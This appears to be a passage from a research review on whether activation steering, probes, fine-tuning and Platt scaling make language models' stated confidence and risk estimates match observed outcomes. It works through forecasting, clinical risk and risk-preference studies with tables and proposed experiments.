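Nikas and colleagues also ran the closest existing test of whether steering improves on post-hoc calibration alone. They applied four calibrators to seven models, with and without steering, fitting each calibrator on separate questions. Since a calibrator can correct average confidence but can't improve how answers are ranked by confidence, any remaining gain in AUC-EURO should reflect better information about which answers are right, or a change in the answers themselves. For token-probability confidence, steering still helped after calibration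 in only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. In the other six, calibrating the original model's confidence did as well as combining calibration with steering. The test used ambiguity vectors, so a vector for stated confidence or a per-question method might still do better.

### Training on real outcomes

Researchers can also train a model directly on the probabilities it gives. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict news events 7 to 90 days ahead. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. The model received only information from before a cut-off date, reasoned about it and gave a probability. The outcome was then determined from later news reports.

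For each training question, the model produces eight forecasts. A proper scoring rule rates each one against the outcome, and training makes forecasts that score above the group's average more likely. If the event happened, the highest forecast always scores best, even if it was far too confident. The model becomes calibrated only over many questions. Training pushes its forecasts up when events happen and down when they don't. If similar events happen 30% of the time, these pushes balance once the model states about 30%.

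Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules. Under all of them, reporting the true probability gives the best average score, but they penalize mistakes differently. If an event happens after the model gave it a 10% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty, −log p, is 2.3. If the model had given it 1%, the Brier penalty would rise only to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty would double to 4.6. Training with the logarithmic rule therefore discourages extreme forecasts more strongly than training with the Brier rule.

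They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on another 965.

| Training reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses errors near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

The logarithmic reward gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, which is close to the roughly 0.03 that even a perfectly calibrated model would show on about 1,000 questions. The improvement over the original model is statistically clear, but the main comparison uses one training run per reward, so the small differences between the better rewards may be due to chance.

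Training also did more than correct the average forecast. Shifting every forecast by the same amount could have lowered the original Brier score to 0.174 at best, compared with 0.165 after training. Part of the extra gain may come from less random variation between forecasts of the same question, which averaging several forecasts would also reduce. The main results don't include the original model with Platt scaling, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall in ECE required training.

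### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled answers | Access to the model | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A few hundred | The stated number | Almost none |
| Reporting a probe | 25 to 1,000 in the ACUTE tests | Activations | Almost none |
| SteerConf | None | Replies only | Several more replies |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 to 7,000 in these studies | Ability to train it | None after training |
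| Fixed steering | Enough to choose the strength | Ability to edit activations | Almost none |
| Adaptive steering | Enough for a probe and the strengths | Ability to edit activations | 50 ratings in Miao and Ungar's method |

Steering still requires labeled data, because researchers need known answers to decide how strongly to steer. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can also read them, so a probe is an option wherever steering is. Steering is quicker to set up than fine-tuning, and an operator can adjust it or switch it off without keeping a second version of the model. That makes it useful for experiments and for changing how a model hedges. For a numerical confidence or risk estimate that a user or another program will read, Platt scaling is better when only the average is wrong, and a probe is better when the ranking is also poor.

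To find out whether steering adds anything, researchers would have to give every method the same labelled questions and score them all on the same new ones. They would need to include Platt scaling of the unsteered confidence, the probe alone, and steered confidence with Platt scaling on top, and report a Brier score and an AUROC for each. A second experiment would let the model act on its confidence, for example by searching for information or withholding an answer, and compare a steered model with one given the probe's estimate in its prompt. This would show whether changing the activations leads to better decisions.

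## Does steering make stated risks match observed outcomes?

There is no direct evidence that it does, because a search found no studies that steered the risk a model states for a real event and then scored that risk against the outcome. In the closest experiments, researchers read a forecasting model's activations without changing them, steered a model's judgement about whether a patient is in danger, or steered its willingness to gamble. Results from quiz questions may not apply either, because the risk of an event differs from confidence in an answer in ways that affect how steering would work.

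### How the risk of an event differs from confidence in an answer

A model that knew enough could answer every quiz question correctly with 100% confidence, but events are often uncertain even for a forecaster who uses all the available information perfectly. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) asked models whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, based on facts such as age and occupation. Two people who match on all these facts can have different incomes, so the best possible estimate for both is usually between 0 and 100%.

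Each event, such as an election, also happens only once. Miao and Ungar ran the model on each mathematics problem 50 times, so for a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, their measured accuracy had a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The outcome of a single event with a 30% chance, recorded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 46 points. A probe for event risk therefore needs many more cases to learn equally well.

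Base rates vary between populations. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested models on 400 patient cases. Of the 200 that a doctor wrote for the study, 66% contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the 200 real patient messages. Suppose that a model's risks are calibrated on cases with base rate π, and that hazardous and harmless cases each look the same in a new population with base rate π′. Bayes' rule then gives the correct new risk:

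logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

When the base rate falls from 66% to 6%, a risk of 80% becomes 12%, so a steering strength tuned on the doctor's cases could leave the model's risk estimates far too high on real messages.

Outcomes can also take months to arrive. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.186 for GPT-4o forecasts checked about 240 days after they were made. Conditions may have changed by the time a researcher can use such outcomes to tune a steering vector.

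Finally, an overconfident risk estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose a model states a 90% risk for half of its cases and a 10% risk for the other half, but the events happen in 70% of the first half and 30% of the second. The average stated risk equals the base rate of 50%, but the ECE is 0.20. Lowering every risk by 10 points reduces the error in the first half but increases it in the second, which leaves the ECE at 0.20 and makes the Brier score slightly worse. Temperature scaling with T = 2.6 corrects both halves. A fixed vector that raises or lowers all risks can't do this. The vector would have to pull risks towards the middle, or its sign would have to depend on the case.

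### How well stated risks match outcomes

Cruz and colleagues used the folktexts software package to test 17 models on five prediction tasks built from the census data. They got risk scores in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between "below $50,000" and "above $50,000", and the score is the probability of the second option's token divided by the combined probability of both options' tokens. In the numeric version, the model writes a probability between 0 and 1, so the score is a stated risk. The table shows results for the income task, based on 160,000 test cases.

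| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | Brier, multiple choice | Brier, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

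With multiple choice, the base models were underconfident because their scores clustered around 0.5. The instruction-tuned models were overconfident and often gave scores near 0 or 1, even when the prompt contained little information. Cruz and colleagues varied the number of facts about each person and found that the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version.

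Asking for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer improved calibration in most instruction-tuned models but slightly worsened discrimination. The improvement can determine whether a score is useful at all. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, judging by the accuracy of models that gave everyone the same answer. Stating 37% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice scores did no better, but its stated risks did much better. A conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records did better still, with a Brier score of 0.13 and an ECE of 0.00.

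These models date from 2024 or earlier, but some newer ones also state poorly calibrated risks. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave models hospital records and asked for the probability that the patient would die in hospital or develop sepsis within six hours. The last two rows show a small model they trained for the task in two stages.

| Model | ECE, deaths | ECE, sepsis | Brier, deaths | Brier, sepsis |
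|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.085 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.185 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.427 | 0.679 | 0.309 | 0.527 |
| TRIAGE, first stage | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
| TRIAGE, both stages | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.035 |

On sepsis, stating a 5% risk for every case would probably give a Brier score of at most about 0.048, much better than GPT-5.1's 0.084. This estimate relies on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which Jang and colleagues also report and which is about equal to the base rate when a model ranks cases at random. Qwen3 4B ranked the sepsis cases only slightly better than chance and had an AUPRC of 0.05, so probably no more than about 5% of the cases were positive. Its average stated risk must have been around 70%.

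### What training achieves

Jang and colleagues trace part of the problem to written reasoning. They asked gpt-oss-120b to reason about whether each patient would die and then answer yes or no, and they measured the token probabilities of the two answers. The model gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients. In 71.7% of cases, its reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die". A steering vector added only at the answer token would probably have to overcome that written verdict.

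TRIAGE therefore trains the model to write down the evidence for each outcome, without stating a verdict, before it answers. The risk is the token probability of the positive answer. In the first stage, the model learns from examples that a stronger model wrote. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for giving higher risks to patients who have the outcome than to patients who don't, while a separate loss trains the answer probability directly. The average ECE over five datasets was 0.180 after the first stage and 0.038 after the second.

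Platt scaling, a simpler correction, might have achieved much of the second stage's gain. On the first dataset of deaths, AUROC rose only from 0.869 to 0.873 while the Brier score fell from 0.149 to 0.089, so most of the improvement was in calibration. Jang and colleagues had also given the model extra training examples of the rarer outcome. By the base-rate formula, the extra examples tend to raise every predicted log-odds by about the same amount, which the offset in Platt scaling can undo. Their main results don't include Platt scaling of the first-stage model, so it's unclear how much the second stage added beyond that correction.

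Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, train classifiers on a language model's internal representation of clinical notes. The model never states a risk itself. To deal with the problem that each patient has only one outcome, they find the K most similar patients in the training data and compute the share who had the event:

q(x) = (1/K) Σ yⱼ

The training loss then pulls the patient's predicted risk towards q(x), most strongly when similar patients had mixed outcomes. For death within 30 days, CURA lowered BioGPT's Brier score from 0.064 to 0.038 and raised its AUROC from 0.881 to 0.890. Both versions used a loss that weights the two outcomes differently, which can itself distort predicted risks.

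A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee useful risk estimates. For stays in intensive care longer than a day, CURA reduced the score from 0.105 to 0.085. But the AUPRC was only 0.035, which suggests that no more than about 3.5% of cases were positive. Predicting a 3.5% risk for every case would give a Brier score of about 0.034, lower than CURA's.

### Reading a forecaster's activations

A probe's confidence in a model's forecast can be better calibrated than the confidence the model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reads news articles, reasons, gives a short answer such as a name, and states the probability that its answer will prove correct. This probability mixes confidence and risk estimation, because it concerns the model's own answer but depends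 on a future outcome.

They trained probes to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. The best-calibrated kind looks at which features of the activations tend to occur together across the text:

S = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

Each row of X is the activation at one of N tokens. The probe learns two matrices, L and R, that each reduce an activation to a few features. Each entry of S is the average product of a feature from L and a feature from R. A weighted sum of these entries gives the confidence estimate. Sarfati and colleagues used this probe for Eternis-Forecaster and other kinds of probe for two general-purpose models.

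| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated 93% confidence, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, they were right 44% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence but ranked the forecasts no better than the stated confidence did. Platt scaling of the stated confidence, fitted on the same labelled forecasts, might therefore have done as well. In the GLM models, the probe also ranked forecasts better than the stated confidence did. After Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the reasoning already revealed the answer or a probability, this advantage remained clear in GLM-4.5-Air but not in GLM-4.7-Flash.

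For a model trained to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, recalibrating the stated numbers with isotonic regression gave an ECE of 0.125. This was slightly better than a probe's 0.143, although the probe ranked answers better than any alternative. The forecasting probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, an unfamiliar news source, but was still lower than the 0.178 for stated confidence.

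When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its confidence correlated at 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning. Much of the forecast therefore seems to be settled by the end of the prompt, so steering there might have more effect than steering later. Sarfati and colleagues never changed the activations, so their results don't show that steering would work.

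They also removed real articles from the prompt or inserted fake ones. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, so both seem to respond to the same evidence.

### Steering a model towards hazards it misses

Basu and colleagues come closest to steering a judgement about real risk. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to respond to their 400 patient cases, 144 of which a panel of doctors had judged to contain a hazard. A program searched each response for words that signal an emergency or urgent problem. By this measure, the model caught 65 hazards and missed 79.

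A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues conclude that the activations encode information about hazards that the model's answers leave out. However, the probe's score could partly reflect where the cases came from. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of 83%. Testing the probe separately on the doctor's cases and the real messages would show how well it detects the hazards themselves.

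Basu and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation on missed hazards from its average on detected ones. They scaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by a factor α and added it to the activation at the last token. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features that researchers can turn up or down. In Steerling 8B, a model built around named medical concepts, they changed the concepts directly.

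| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random vector, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Hazard concepts in Steerling 8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling 8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

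The strongest steering (α = 10) raised detected hazards from 65 to 80. This gain looks better than chance, since a random vector at half that strength lost more detections than it gained, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at full strength. The strength may also have been too low to show the vector's full effect, since Ji and colleagues found with their hedging vector that Qwen responds less than other models to a vector of length 1.

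The experiment has other problems that could make steering look better than it is. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it. Their main results also leave out how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model call everything urgent would look like a success. If 6% of 1,000 patient messages contained a hazard, raising the detection rate from 65 to 80 out of 144 would catch about 6 more hazards. If steering also raised the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points, it would produce 47 more false alarms.

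A refined word search, which also recognised advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider, raised the unsteered detection rate from 45% to 73%. About 40 of the 79 misses were therefore probably detections worded in ways the original search didn't recognise. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the measured effect of steering, because the same search scored both conditions. But they also used that search to sort cases into the two groups from which they built the vector, so the vector may partly represent a way of phrasing medical advice.

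Even without these problems, the experiment would provide little evidence about calibration. Each model response counts as detecting or missing a hazard, so there is no stated probability to compare with a frequency. The labels are also doctors' judgements about what the patient needs rather than records of what happened.

### Willingness to take risks

Other studies steer "risk" in a different sense. A person offered either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000 may take the certain money while fully accepting that the chance is 80%. Economists describe this with a utility function u, which measures how much each amount is worth to the person. The person gambles if

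0.8 · u(4,000) > u(3,000)

If utility is proportional to money, the left side is 3,200 and the person gambles. If utility grows with the square root of money, the left side is 50.6 and the right side is 54.8, so the person takes the certain amount. The probability is the same in both cases. Steering a model towards caution could therefore change its choice without making its risk estimates more accurate.

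Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, steered choices of this kind in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model make 3,000 choices between two gambles, and after each choice they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one. The gambles it chose most often showed which combinations of probabilities it preferred. They used regression to find a vector in the model's activations that predicted these preferences. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

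The vector that changed the model's choices also changed its ratings of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, on a scale from 1 ("not at all" risky) to 7 ("extremely risky"). These ratings can't be checked against observed outcomes, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency and the scale mixes the likelihood of harm with its severity. Steering was most effective at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, which suggests that the vector affects them differently.

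In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes what a model says about risk and how it acts together. They compared nine ways of building steering vectors in four open models. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can turn over more cards or pump a balloon further for a larger reward, at the risk of losing. They measured self-report with a personality questionnaire and another about willingness to do risky activities.

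For each vector, they measured the difference between steering at +α and at −α, then divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. They counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors. The table gives the median effects.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
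| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of people changed how the models described themselves but not how they played. Vectors from the models' own choices changed only how they played, and this effect fell to 7% of its size in the other game. Only vectors from instructions changed both, but they kept just 32% of their effect on behaviour after Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for surface features such as choosing larger quantities. Combining a vector for behaviour with one for self-report could make a model claim to be more cautious while playing more recklessly.

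Neither the games nor the questionnaires require the model to state the probability of an event, but both findings matter for steering stated risks. A vector that appears to raise a model's risk estimates might only make it write larger numbers. Even if steering made a model's stated risk of sepsis accurate, the model's treatment recommendations might not change.

### An experiment that would settle the question

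A researcher first has to decide which risk the model should state. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) points out that past decisions affect recorded outcomes. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat three quarters of them. The recorded death rate is 25%. A model that states 25% is calibrated on the records but misleads a doctor who wants to know the risk without treatment.

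If Y(0) is the outcome without treatment, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and X is what the records contain about a patient, the doctor needs

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The right side uses only untreated patients. The two sides are equal if X contains everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. To estimate calibration for all patients, the researcher can weight each untreated patient by 1/P(T = 0 | X), so that the kinds of patients doctors usually treat are not underrepresented. Forecasts of news events mostly avoid this problem because they rarely affect the outcome, so they would be a good place to start.

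The researcher should split the data by time, building the vector from the oldest cases, choosing its strength on later ones and testing it on the most recent. All outcomes used for tuning must be known before the first test forecast. If forecasts cover the next 90 days, one made on 1 March may still be unresolved on 1 May, so it can't help choose a strength for forecasts that start then. The test events should also fall after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may have read about the outcomes.

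As with confidence in answers, the most important comparison is between Platt scaling of the unsteered risks and Platt scaling of the steered ones, using the same labelled cases for both. A model that always states the base rate from the tuning period should be included too. For rare events, ECE alone can be very misleading. If an event happens in 5% of cases, a model that always states 0% has an ECE of only 0.05. A better measure is the skill score:

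skill = 1 − (Brier score of the model) / (Brier score of the base rate)

A positive score means that the model's risks are more accurate than the base rate. GPT-5.1's skill on the sepsis task is negative.

Calibration also has to hold within subgroups. Suppose a model states a 30% risk for everyone in two equally large groups, and the event happens to 20% of one and 40% of the other. The overall ECE is zero, but every stated risk is off by 10 points. A fixed vector that shifts both groups by the same amount can't correct this. Cruz and colleagues found differences of this kind in some models. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 17 points lower than Asian people.

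Checking subgroups takes a lot of data. In a group of 500 people with a 5% risk, about 25 will have the outcome, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 3% to 7%. News questions raise a similar problem because several may depend on the same election or war. The bootstrap should resample events with all their questions, so that one surprising result doesn't count as many independent errors.

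The researcher should then apply the same vector and strength, without retuning, to a population with a different base rate, such as another hospital's patients. The researcher should also test Platt scaling, as fitted at the first hospital, on this population, because the shift would affect it too. If steering kept stated risks closer to observed outcomes than Platt scaling did, it would have an advantage that the original test could not detect.
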